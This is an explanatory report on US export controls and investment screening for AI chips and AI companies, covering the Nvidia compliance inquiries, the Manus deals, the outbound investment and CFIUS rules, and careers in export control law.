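A hold can fail before anyone disagrees about it, as a case at another chipmaker shows. In 2024, BIS fined GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips for other firms, $500,000 for sending 74 shipments worth $17.1 million to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries had screening software, but it did not flag the shipments because a data-entry error kept it from identifying SJ Semiconductor as a party to the transactions. The company disclosed the violations itself, which helps explain why the fine was only about 3 percent of the shipments'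 value.

At Applied Materials, the software correctly blocked the shipments to SMIC, but the trade staff overrode it. A company therefore needs a second person to approve any release, preferably someone who reads the rule differently from the first.

It is not clear who at Nvidia made the final decisions on compliance. Huang repeatedly named Teter as responsible for export compliance and customer checks. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter told lawmakers that "it really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge", Cyprus Mail reports.

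Teter oversaw Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance operations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). The same executive therefore had to argue for access to foreign markets and decide which foreign customers to refuse. Many general counsel hold several such jobs, which has advantages because a lawyer who helped negotiate a license condition knows what it means. But an official who hears that lawyer call the controls excessive has reason to wonder how strictly the company applies them.

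The 2025 block shows that someone at Nvidia could cut off a very large customer. It is weaker evidence that the compliance staff could have done so alone, because the block followed a request from federal investigators, and any sales executive would take such a request seriously.

### The board committee

On November 17, 2026, five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors. Its chair, Suzanne Nora Johnson, is a former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs who joined Nvidia's board in July, according to *Nvidia's board sets up an export control committee after Huang's exit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The other members are Stephen Neal, a lawyer who used to lead the firm Cooley, and John Dabiri, an engineering professor at Caltech.

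None of the three built a career in export controls, so the committee will rely on the outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance that it plans to hire. The announcement did not name them. Their effectiveness will depend largely on whether they can choose which customer files to examine or see only what management sends them.

Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams now report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on day-to-day operations. An analyst who thinks the company is ignoring a red flag can take the problem to directors without first persuading the general counsel. Colette Kress was interim chief executive when the board set this up. The board has since reinstated Huang, so the teams presumably report to him on daily operations, although lawmakers and the board's investigators are examining, among other things, his own dealings with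 a customer.

In the November 30 announcement, Nvidia said it would add a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. It was still considering outside candidates. A new vice president will also lead a team that evaluates the national security risks of products, services and customers, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Two teams and a senior officer will have some responsibility for judging customers. Unless Nvidia decides which of them has the final say, it could face the same confusion Meeks described.

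Nvidia did not immediately say whether the committee can halt sales that compliance staff flag, according to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026). Even with that power, a committee that must meet only once a quarter could not review individual orders. It could require that flagged orders stay on hold until compliance staff release them, and that a report be made whenever an executive overrules the staff, but neither announcement mentions such a rule.

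The committee also protects the directors. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect a board to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important legal risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose board had no system for overseeing food safety. Nvidia's directors can now point to a committee and its minutes as evidence of oversight. But if the minutes show that the directors ignored a warning from the compliance team, the directors will be worse off than if they had never received it.

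### Nvidia's defense and its critics

In a prepared statement before his first interview, Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export control laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Nvidia also argues that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily. At the time, Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and BIS had not sent Nvidia a private "is informed" letter about it. Gioino (2026) reports both arguments in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in its chip smuggling investigations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

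Critics reply that Nvidia should have known more. John Moolenaar said it was surprising that a company with vast resources was "unable - or unwilling" to uncover basic facts about its customers that news organizations had found (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company. When lawmakers asked Teter about companies that Chinese buyers wanted to use as go-betweens for H200s, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the Republican summary of his interview. Such diversion matters legally because H200 applications must identify the buyer and rule out military use.

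Huang's statements hurt the defense. In 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By December 2026 he had retreated from that claim, although accounts differ on how far. Gioino quotes Meeks as saying that Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had been diverted. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks says Huang did not specify that the chips were Nvidia's. According to the Republican summary, Huang said only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them.

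Mast also accused Huang of "willful blindness". He was talking about Huang's attitude to national security, but the phrase resembles the EAR's test for knowledge. Huang's poor memory of Megaspeed does not establish what Nvidia knew. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so the emails of the sales and compliance staff who handled the account, which are not public, will probably matter more than Huang's testimony.

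Nvidia's best argument may be that the government knew more about Megaspeed than the company did, yet took less action. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but did not list it until late November 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the delay. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Lutnick that his department had held back despite repeated national security warnings. In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice credited the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick.

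Commerce might say that a public listing would have alerted Megaspeed while agents were still gathering evidence. That reason weakened after agents interviewed Alice Huang in person in June 2025, and it never applied to a confidential letter to Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked Lutnick for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS has issued since January 2025. A letter to Nvidia about Megaspeed would contradict Nvidia's account. If there was no such letter, Nvidia's "no sell" list was the main thing stopping Megaspeed from getting more of its chips for up to 17 months, and other chip suppliers had no official notice to refuse Megaspeed.

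## Screening investment: the Manus deals

A company can build an AI product without buying any advanced chips. Manus, which launched in March 2025, makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its agents ran on models from other developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba, and it kept its data on Western companies' cloud servers outside China. Chip controls gave the US government little power over such a company, and the American and Chinese governments turned to investment law instead.

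In April 2025, the venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether new restrictions on American investment in China covered the deal. Several law firms had advised Benchmark that the restrictions did not apply. The Treasury has not announced a finding about Benchmark. Its first civil penalty under the rules, announced in October 2026, was against a different investor.

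Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities investigated, and on April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*).

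Manus's founders and investors then bought the company back, according to an AFP report cited in Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). On October 8, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors led by two Chinese firms, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital.

### What Americans may fund in China

The American rules for screening outbound investment took effect on January 2, 2025. They bind "US persons", which Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) defines as citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. The only country of concern so far is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The rules cover purchases of shares, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures and some stakes in foreign funds, but generally not purchases of publicly traded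 shares.

The Treasury does not license these investments. The investor decides whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or outside the rules, and must report a notifiable deal within 30 days of closing. For AI, the category depends on what the Chinese company develops:

| | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |
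| Use | Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots |

An AI system that meets neither test falls outside the rules. For scale, the 758 H100s at BIS's remote access threshold could perform 10^23 operations in about four days and 10^25 in a little over a year at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed.

For chip companies, the rules use BIS's classifications. An American may not invest in a Chinese company that designs chips meeting the thresholds in 3A090.a, and must usually notify the government of an investment in one that designs less advanced chips.

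Investors cannot avoid these duties by asking no questions, because under the 2024 rule the Treasury may treat an investor who failed to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" as having had reason to know the facts (US Treasury, 2024). The Treasury estimated that the extra research would take up to 40 hours per deal and a notification another 50. For its cost estimate, it assumed an upper limit of 318 notifications a year, but it received about 100 in the first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

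### Did the rules cover Benchmark's investment?

Benchmark is a US person and venture capital firms normally buy shares, so the open questions were whether Manus counted as Chinese and whether it developed the kind of AI the rules cover.

Benchmark's lawyers argued that Manus was not Chinese-based. Butterfly Effect's legal home was the Cayman Islands, and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. But a company with a Cayman parent is still covered by the rules if its management runs it from China, or if Chinese citizens or companies together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. Chinese citizens who are also US citizens or permanent residents don't count toward that half. The ownership test also extends to companies that such a company owns, according to a copy of the rule published by CustomsMobile (2024). A foreign parent can be covered too if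 a Chinese business accounts for most of its revenue or spending.

Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025) described Manus as headquartered in Beijing. The company had Chinese founders and funding from Tencent and HSG, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm. Benchmark would have needed a detailed list of shareholders and evidence of where the managers worked to show that Manus fell outside all these tests. Based on public information, this was the weaker of the lawyers' two arguments.

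The stronger argument was that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds a product around other developers' models. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) explains that the current rules cover work on a third-party model only if it amounts to development, such as "substantial modification". Sending requests to Anthropic's Claude would not qualify. But Semafor reported that Manus also fine-tuned some models, meaning it trained them further for its own purposes.

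Suppose Manus had adapted Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with about 72 billion parameters, or weights. Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 operations

That is 78 times the notification threshold but below the threshold for a ban. Fine-tuning the model on another billion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/200 of the notification threshold. So if the fine-tuning counted as development, the result would depend on whether Benchmark had to include Alibaba's original training. The threshold concerns how the system was trained and does not specify who must have trained it, which favors including Alibaba's training.

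In this example, Benchmark's worst likely outcome was a missed notification, not a prohibited deal. At the Treasury's higher labor estimate of $290 an hour, 50 hours of work on a notification would have cost $14,500, a small expense for a $75 million round. A lawyer might still have advised against filing as a precaution, because it would prompt questions and make it harder to argue later that the rules didn't cover Manus.

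Amidi, the parent of the startup investor Plug and Play, paid the first penalty under the Treasury's outbound investment program. It paid $200,000 for not notifying the Treasury of a $92,478 investment by its Chinese fund in a Shanghai robotics company. The fund invested in April 2025, the same month as Benchmark's deal. The Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) says the Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, and suggests that the company's work on controlling robots made the investment notifiable.

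### The move to Singapore

After a company moves to Singapore, Americans who buy shares in it still face the same American restrictions if Chinese citizens own half of it. A founder who becomes a Singaporean citizen no longer counts toward that half, because China does not recognize dual nationality. New investors from other countries can also dilute the Chinese owners' stake below 50 percent.

Meta had a simpler way to comply, because the rules exempt an American buyer that acquires every Chinese-held stake, as long as the acquired company no longer counts as Chinese afterward. Meta said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China. If so, the purchase probably qualified for the exemption, and it fit the purpose of the American rules because the technology and staff would move to an American company.

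For the same reason, China had grounds to object. Small reports that Chinese officials investigated whether the deal broke laws on exports and technology transfer. The final order instead prohibited foreign investment in Manus, according to UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

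Founders and investors had used the term "Singapore-washing" for moving to Singapore to avoid both governments. The order showed that Beijing could still undo a sale after a company had moved its headquarters and shed its Chinese staff. In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on leading foundation models, AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). With these controls, founders would know more clearly what they may not take out of China.

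Meta had begun to integrate Manus when China issued its order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) describes how Meta had to cut Manus off from its systems and data. Manus then had to delete some users' data generated since the sale. A lawyer on a similar deal could make Chinese clearance a condition of closing, hold back part of the price, or require the two companies to keep their systems separate until the review ends. The contract also needs to settle who bears the loss if a government intervenes later.

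### From executive order to statute

The outbound rules began as an executive order based on emergency powers. In December 2025, Congress put the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* points out that repealing the program would now effectively require an act of Congress. The COINS Act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the program, extended it to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and told the Treasury to look for deals that investors had not reported.

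The Treasury must issue final regulations by March 13, 2027. It released its proposal on October 22, 2026, with comments due by December 7. The 2025 rules apply until the new ones take effect.

The proposal would prohibit covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever its training compute or use. The Treasury argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can now identify advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). A company that builds an agent on someone else's model would count as a developer, so the wrapper argument would no longer help. A deal like Benchmark's would be illegal if Manus still counted as Chinese.

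Under the proposal, whether a company counts as Chinese would also depend on where its main business takes place, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026). That would make it harder for a company to escape the rules by moving a few executives to Singapore while its engineers stay in Beijing. Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) says the proposal lowers ownership and control thresholds, while National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes 50 percent tests in line with the current ones.

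An investor could ask the Treasury for confidential feedback on whether the proposed rule would ban a deal, but the answer would not bind the department. Investors could keep what they already own, but the ban would cover any later investment in the same company unless they had made a binding commitment to it before the rule took effect.

A flat ban is easier to apply than a compute threshold, but it would also stop Americans from funding a Chinese company that makes, say, a tutoring app. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has often relaxed technology controls. It is uncertain whether the prohibitions will survive the trade talks that suspended the Affiliates Rule.

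### Foreign money in American companies

CFIUS screens foreign investment in American businesses. It had no obvious role when Meta, an American company, bought Manus from its foreign owners. It could have had a role in the sale back, because Tencent and the founders might have gained control of any American operations Manus had.

CFIUS can review a deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, technical information or a say in important decisions. A foreign investor can't avoid review by registering the buyer in Delaware. An example in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.224 Foreign person* treats a company as a foreign person because a foreign national controls it.

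Most filings are voluntary, though a company that closes a deal without one risks having to undo it. Export classification can make a filing mandatory. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the American company designs or makes a "critical technology" and would need a license to export it to the investor. Critical technologies include items that BIS controls for regional stability, including advanced AI chips.

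If a California startup that designs a chip under 3A090.a offers a 10 percent stake with a board seat, a Chinese investor would have to file because BIS requires a license to send the chip to China. A Japanese investor without a Chinese parent generally would not have to file because of the chip. A Singaporean investor appears to have become subject to the filing requirement on November 19, 2026, when BIS added Singapore to the countries that need a license. A lawyer who relied on last year's classification memo could therefore miss a mandatory filing, for which the maximum penalty is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

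The test does not cover a cloud company just for owning H100s, because the company neither designs nor makes them. BIS also withdrew its control on model weights, which removed one reason an AI developer might have had to file.

#### Mitigation and prohibition

After accepting a full notice, CFIUS has 45 days for a review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation. Lawyers from the Treasury and other agencies compare the parties' answers with intelligence about the investor. If they find a risk, they can negotiate a mitigation agreement. An agreement for a chip designer might keep source code away from the investor, guarantee supply to American customers, and put a US citizen in charge of security.

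CFIUS has to keep checking these promises for years. The US Treasury has a monitoring and enforcement office for this, and says a 2024 rule increased penalties and widened CFIUS's subpoena powers. Companies' lawyers try to narrow the terms before signing, because a vague promise to protect "sensitive technology" could turn an ordinary engineering meeting into a violation.

If no agreement would resolve its concerns, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit it. In January 2026, Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up a chip business it had bought from the American company Emcore in 2024 for about $3 million. The business made indium phosphide chips, which send data through optical fiber. The Treasury was concerned about access to Emcore's know-how and the supply of chips to American customers. An export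 license controls a particular shipment or transfer of technology, whereas an owner can direct research, choose customers and keep or dismiss engineers.

Courts can review the procedure behind a president's decision to block a deal, but not the decision itself. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

### Ways around screening

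Both systems apply only when there is a transaction that the law covers. The American outbound rules do not stop a Chinese fund with no American involvement from replacing an American investor. Manus's October 2026 round raised more than six times as much as Benchmark's, and The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026) does not list Benchmark among the investors. The rules may still deny a startup the recruiting help, introductions and reputation that a well-known American investor brings. These benefits are hard to measure, especially once a company is as prominent as Manus.

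Know-how can also move without an investment, as when an engineer changes jobs or a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. A company can license a startup's technology and hire its founders without buying its shares. The company's lawyers would still have to check export rules and decide whether the arrangement amounts to buying a business, but it might not need to make an investment filing.

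## Employers, pay and routes into the work

A new law graduate can work on AI chip cases at the Commerce Department for about $85,000 a year, or at a large law firm for more than twice as much. The government jobs require US citizenship and usually a high-level security clearance, but some are open to people without a law license.

| Job | Law license | Citizenship and clearance | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
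| Commerce lawyer advising BIS | Required | US citizen, Top Secret/SCI | $85,447–$197,200 |
| BIS export policy analyst | Not required | US citizen, Top Secret/SCI | $121,785–$187,093 |
| Supervisor in Justice's National Security Division | Required | US citizen, clearance | $169,279–$197,200 |
| Associate at a large law firm | Required | Usually neither | $225,000–$435,000 before bonuses, on the scale most large firms adopted in late 2023 |
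| In-house lawyer at a chipmaker, cloud company or AI developer | Required | Usually neither | Varies; often includes shares |
| Trade compliance analyst at a company | Not required | Usually neither | Varies |
| Researcher at a policy institute | Not required | Usually neither | Usually well below law firm pay |

SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information, intelligence that staff need extra approval to see.

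### Government jobs

In the first half of 2026, the chief counsel's office that advises BIS was hiring several lawyers in Washington, according to the Commerce Department's *OCC-IS Career Opportunities* (2026). They would mostly work on enforcement, arguing civil cases, helping federal prosecutors, and advising BIS agents on searches and seizures. They might also review draft rules, license applications and CFIUS cases. The office did not offer fully remote work.

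The federal General Schedule (GS) sets pay by grade. For these jobs, the Commerce Department set the following minimum experience, which its general counsel could waive:

| Grade | Minimum experience | Lowest salary in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| GS-11 | Law degree and bar membership | $85,447 |
| GS-12 | One more year, or a strong academic record, relevant courses or an internship | About $102,400 |
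| GS-13 | Two years | $121,785 |
| GS-14 | Three years | $143,913 |
| GS-15 | Four years | $169,279 |

The office accepted bar membership in any state, Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico or the US Virgin Islands. It preferred people who had litigated corporate enforcement cases, and it described knowledge of export controls as "desirable but not required", so a securities or antitrust enforcement lawyer could apply without knowing the EAR. New hires serve a two-year trial period.

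The office has a separate division for policy, legislation and regulations, so applicants who would rather write rules than punish violations may want to ask which division has the vacancy. In 2024 the Commerce Department advertised for a chief to supervise the drafting and review of BIS rules.

BIS policy analysts don't need a degree or a law license. The Commerce Department asks for a year of experience analyzing regulatory issues at the level of the next lower grade. Some analysts prepare disputed license applications for the Operating Committee. A lawyer in this job works on policy, not as the agency's counsel.

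These openings can close within a week. One analyst job was open only from April 10 to April 14, 2026, according to FreshGovJobs' *Export Policy Analyst* (2026), a job board's copy of the notice. FreshGovJobs' *Export Analyst* (2026) lists a one-week application period for a job studying emerging technologies. Someone who checked USAJOBS, the official federal job site, once a month could easily have missed both.

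BIS also hires outside Washington. In April 2026, it offered $78,117 to $172,980 for a specialist to research companies and investigate possible violations (FreshGovJobs' *Export Compliance Specialist*, 2026). The Defense Department has similar policy jobs at its Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), whose analysts represent the department in interagency discussions of dual-use licensing.

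Lawyers who want to work at the Justice Department can choose between the National Security Division in Washington and the US Attorneys' offices around the country. The Justice Department (2026) advertised a supervisor's job in the division as "at-will", and the person hired could not appeal a dismissal to the board that normally hears federal employees' cases. That is a drawback for someone who may have to prosecute a chip smuggler while the White House is negotiating with China.

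The Treasury hires lawyers for its general counsel's office. It also hires sanctions and investment analysts, who need not be lawyers. Congressional committees hire directly and set their own pay. A committee counsel usually has a law degree, but Congress has no general rule requiring its staff to belong to a bar.

#### Getting a clearance

The government investigates an applicant for a security clearance after making a conditional offer, and the process can take many months. Investigators look at finances, criminal records, drug use and foreign ties. Relatives in China will lead to more questions but do not automatically disqualify an applicant, which matters in a field that needs Chinese speakers. Marijuana use remains a risk even where state law allows it, because federal employers follow federal law.

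### Firms, companies and policy institutes

The Customs and International Trade Bar Association tells prospective lawyers that export control practice offers the most job mobility of any trade specialty, including good chances of moving to an in-house job at a company. It describes the work as short advisory matters, often lasting days or weeks, with very little time in court.

The difference in pay between firms and government grows with experience. A lawyer with four years of experience can qualify for GS-15, the top grade in the chief counsel's office, but would earn at most $197,200. On the 2023 law firm scale, the same lawyer would earn $365,000 in their fifth year. Moving to Commerce would cut their pay by at least $167,800 a year, not counting the firm's bonus.

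Large firms do this work mostly in Washington, with smaller groups in New York, California and Asia. They hire many associates from law school and expect them to handle sanctions and CFIUS matters as well as export controls. Many former officials join as "counsel", a title that usually means a senior lawyer who is not a partner.

California, where Nvidia and AMD are based, requires most employers to include a salary range in job advertisements. The range normally leaves out shares, which can be a large part of the pay at a chipmaker. California also lets a lawyer admitted in another state register as in-house counsel without taking its bar exam.

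Firms and companies can hire people who are not US citizens, but the employer may need a deemed export license before a foreign employee can see controlled chip designs. A lawyer who only reads contracts and customer files is less likely to need to see them. Timura and Toussaint mention that BIS's licensing delays have made it harder to bring in foreign employees.

Policy institutes usually want people who can write clearly about technical rules, and many of their experts have another job. Kevin Wolf, for example, was a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology while a partner at a law firm, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Kevin Wolf* (2024).

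### Five careers

**Thea Kendler** started at a law firm, then spent nearly ten years in the chief counsel's office at BIS. She then spent seven years as a national security prosecutor at the Justice Department, where she worked on the case against Huawei. She had specialized in the field for two decades when she returned to BIS to take charge of export control policy as assistant secretary for export administration. Mayer Brown's *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025) announced her return to private practice.

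**Matthew Axelrod** came to export enforcement from criminal law. He clerked for two federal judges (Gibson Dunn's *Matthew S. Axelrod*) and was a federal prosecutor for more than a decade, including in Miami. He also held senior posts at the Justice Department (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Former Prosecutor Tapped for Export Enforcement Slot*). President Biden then chose him to run export enforcement at BIS. In February 2025, he became a partner at Gibson Dunn, where he helps lead a new sanctions and export enforcement group (Gibson Dunn's *Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, Matthew Axelrod* (2025)).

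**Chris Chamberlain** was an auditor at the Department of Homeland Security before he clerked for a judge. He worked in private practice and then led BIS's policy on chipmaking equipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Chris Chamberlain*. He worked in policy at BIS rather than in the counsel's office, but he helped draft regulations. He joined Morrison Foerster in July 2025.

Steven Emme advised Kevin Wolf at BIS for five years, and both men left for the law firm Akin Gump in January 2017 (Akin Gump, 2017). Emme later returned to BIS as its chief strategy officer, then went back to the firm, now called Akin.

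**Meghan Harris** took a route through industry. She held senior positions at BIS and the National Security Council during the first Trump administration, then directed policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries (Export Compliance Daily, *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*). In January 2026, the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies put her in charge of a new export control practice (Semicon Leaders Asia, *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice*, 2026). People can do policy and advisory jobs like these without a law license.

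Employers wrote most of these biographies, and employers publicize people whose careers went well. The examples show which career moves are possible but not how often people who try them succeed.

### What to learn

#### The regulations

A Commerce Department posting shows that some BIS jobs require experience interpreting and applying the EAR. A beginner can learn a lot by working through a single sale, from the server's data sheet to the end use, once under the rules in force in October 2026 and once under the current ones. The definitions and the notes below each paragraph are usually the hard part.

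#### Chips and data centers

A lawyer doesn't need to design a processor but should be able to tell when an engineer's answer doesn't make sense. For example, Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s uses up to about 10 kilowatts. A customer who orders 1,000 of these servers needs about 10 megawatts to run them, plus power for cooling. If the customer's data center lease provides 3 megawatts, the lawyer should ask where the other servers are going.

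#### Chinese ownership

Company names in English are often informal translations, so a search should start with the Chinese characters and the company's registration number. China's official company register lists shareholders, though foreign users sometimes have trouble accessing it. The lawyer then has to trace each corporate shareholder upward and check addresses, directors and former names. In the Cadence case, the customer's English alias was designed to hide it from searches in English. Reading Chinese is therefore a considerable advantage, even for a lawyer who never speaks it at work.

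#### Administrative law

ECRA blocks the usual lawsuits against BIS rules, but lawyers still need to know how much weight courts give an agency's interpretations. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. But under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court may defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulation if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's fair and considered judgment.

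A lawyer defending a data center supplier would cite *Kisor* to argue that BIS's new reading of "for an entity" came as an unfair surprise.

### How the BIS departures changed hiring

Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled staff had left over 18 months, including experts on chips and enforcement (CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). The estimate comes from four people who spoke anonymously and criticized the department's leaders. But a federal registry supports part of their account. It listed the bureau's chief of staff post and the top deputy posts in export administration and enforcement as vacant.

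Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese were among the first to leave. Borman had spent 24 years in senior BIS posts, according to a University of Maryland biography, and Albanese directed the office for national security controls. Harris told Export Compliance Daily that people who can write such technical rules are "not easily replaced". A former official said that in many areas of technology, BIS had only one employee with the necessary expertise.

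Law firms hired many of the people who left:

- Akin (2025) took on Borman and Albanese. The firm has also hired a former BIS chief counsel, Opher Shweiki, and in January 2026 it added a former deputy chief from Justice's National Security Division (Akin (2026)).
- Aaron Amundson joined Latham & Watkins after nearly two decades in government (Latham & Watkins' *Former US Commerce Department Bureau of Industry and Security Leader Joins Latham* (2025)).
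- Matt Rosenbaum, a former prosecutor and Commerce senior counsel, became a partner at Holland & Knight (Holland & Knight's *Former Federal Prosecutor and Senior Enforcement Official for U.S. Export Controls* (2025)).
- Jason Lebowitz left the chief counsel's office for Morrison Foerster (2026) in May 2026.

In October 2026, two former prosecutors with experience at the Justice and Commerce departments opened their own firm, according to Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop*.

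BIS has lost people who could have taught new staff, but a capable newcomer there may get serious work sooner. At law firms, former officials bring in clients and so create work for associates, but they also compete with experienced associates for senior jobs.

The administration has asked Congress to expand BIS greatly. Its request for fiscal 2027 included 1,077 positions, nearly 290 additional enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. In July, Kessler also asked for money to hire engineers and other technical experts (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). The expansion depends on Congress funding the positions and BIS filling them. It might not add many jobs for lawyers, because the chief counsel's office is not part of BIS.

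The November 2026 rule has probably increased demand faster outside government than inside it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells companies that own, finance or supply foreign data centers to check their customers' ownership. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a missing license could delay a project and reduce the value of their collateral. Much of the work is due by February 17, 2027, so companies may rely on outside lawyers first and decide later whether they need permanent staff. Law firms benefit from making the rule sound demanding, but the deadline and the license requirements are in the regulation.

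### Ways in at the end of 2026

Congress offers the clearest opening with a known date. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The majority party on a House committee usually controls about two-thirds of the staff budget, so Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee can hire while Republicans lose positions. Applicants should contact the committee's members and staff directors now, because many of these jobs never appear on USAJOBS.

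The chief counsel's notice, which covered several positions, closed on July 6, 2026. The office invited lawyers to email it directly as well as apply through USAJOBS, so a short inquiry is reasonable even without a current notice. In an older, undated notice titled *Attorney-Advisor*, the Commerce Department sought recent law graduates at GS-11, which shows that the office has sometimes been willing to train beginners.

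The Justice Department has traditionally hired new graduates through the Attorney General's Honors Program and taken applications in late summer. A student who wants to start there should confirm the dates of the next intake, and whether the National Security Division is taking part, before turning down other work.

A private firm or company is probably the more dependable first step for someone who needs a job in early 2027. Trade compliance work is also open to people without a law degree. Nvidia's new team for assessing customers is one place to look.

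A student can also show ability by sending BIS a comment on the November rule before January 19. A useful comment could show with numbers how two readings of one unclear phrase, such as "significant" computing power, would affect a real data center. Employers can judge such a comment more easily than a general interest in AI.

### Rules on changing sides

A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 207, restricts what former officials may do for clients:

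- They may never contact the government on a client's behalf about a particular case or license application on which they worked personally and substantially.
- For two years, they may not do so about cases that were pending under their responsibility during their last year, even if they did no work on them.
- For one year, senior officials may not ask their former agency for official action on a client's behalf. This normally covers an assistant secretary but not a GS-15 lawyer.

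The first two limits apply to matters with specific parties, not to general rules. A lawyer who helped draft the November 2026 rule could leave BIS and immediately start explaining it to data center companies. Senior officials also may not advise foreign governments for a year after leaving, but this ban does not cover ordinary private Chinese companies.

Bar rules are stricter about matters the lawyer worked on in government. Rule 1.11 of the District of Columbia's rules for lawyers prohibits a former government lawyer from working on the same matter or a substantially related one, even behind the scenes. The rest of the firm can usually take the case if it "screens" the lawyer, which means keeping them away from the files, the discussions and any share of the fee.

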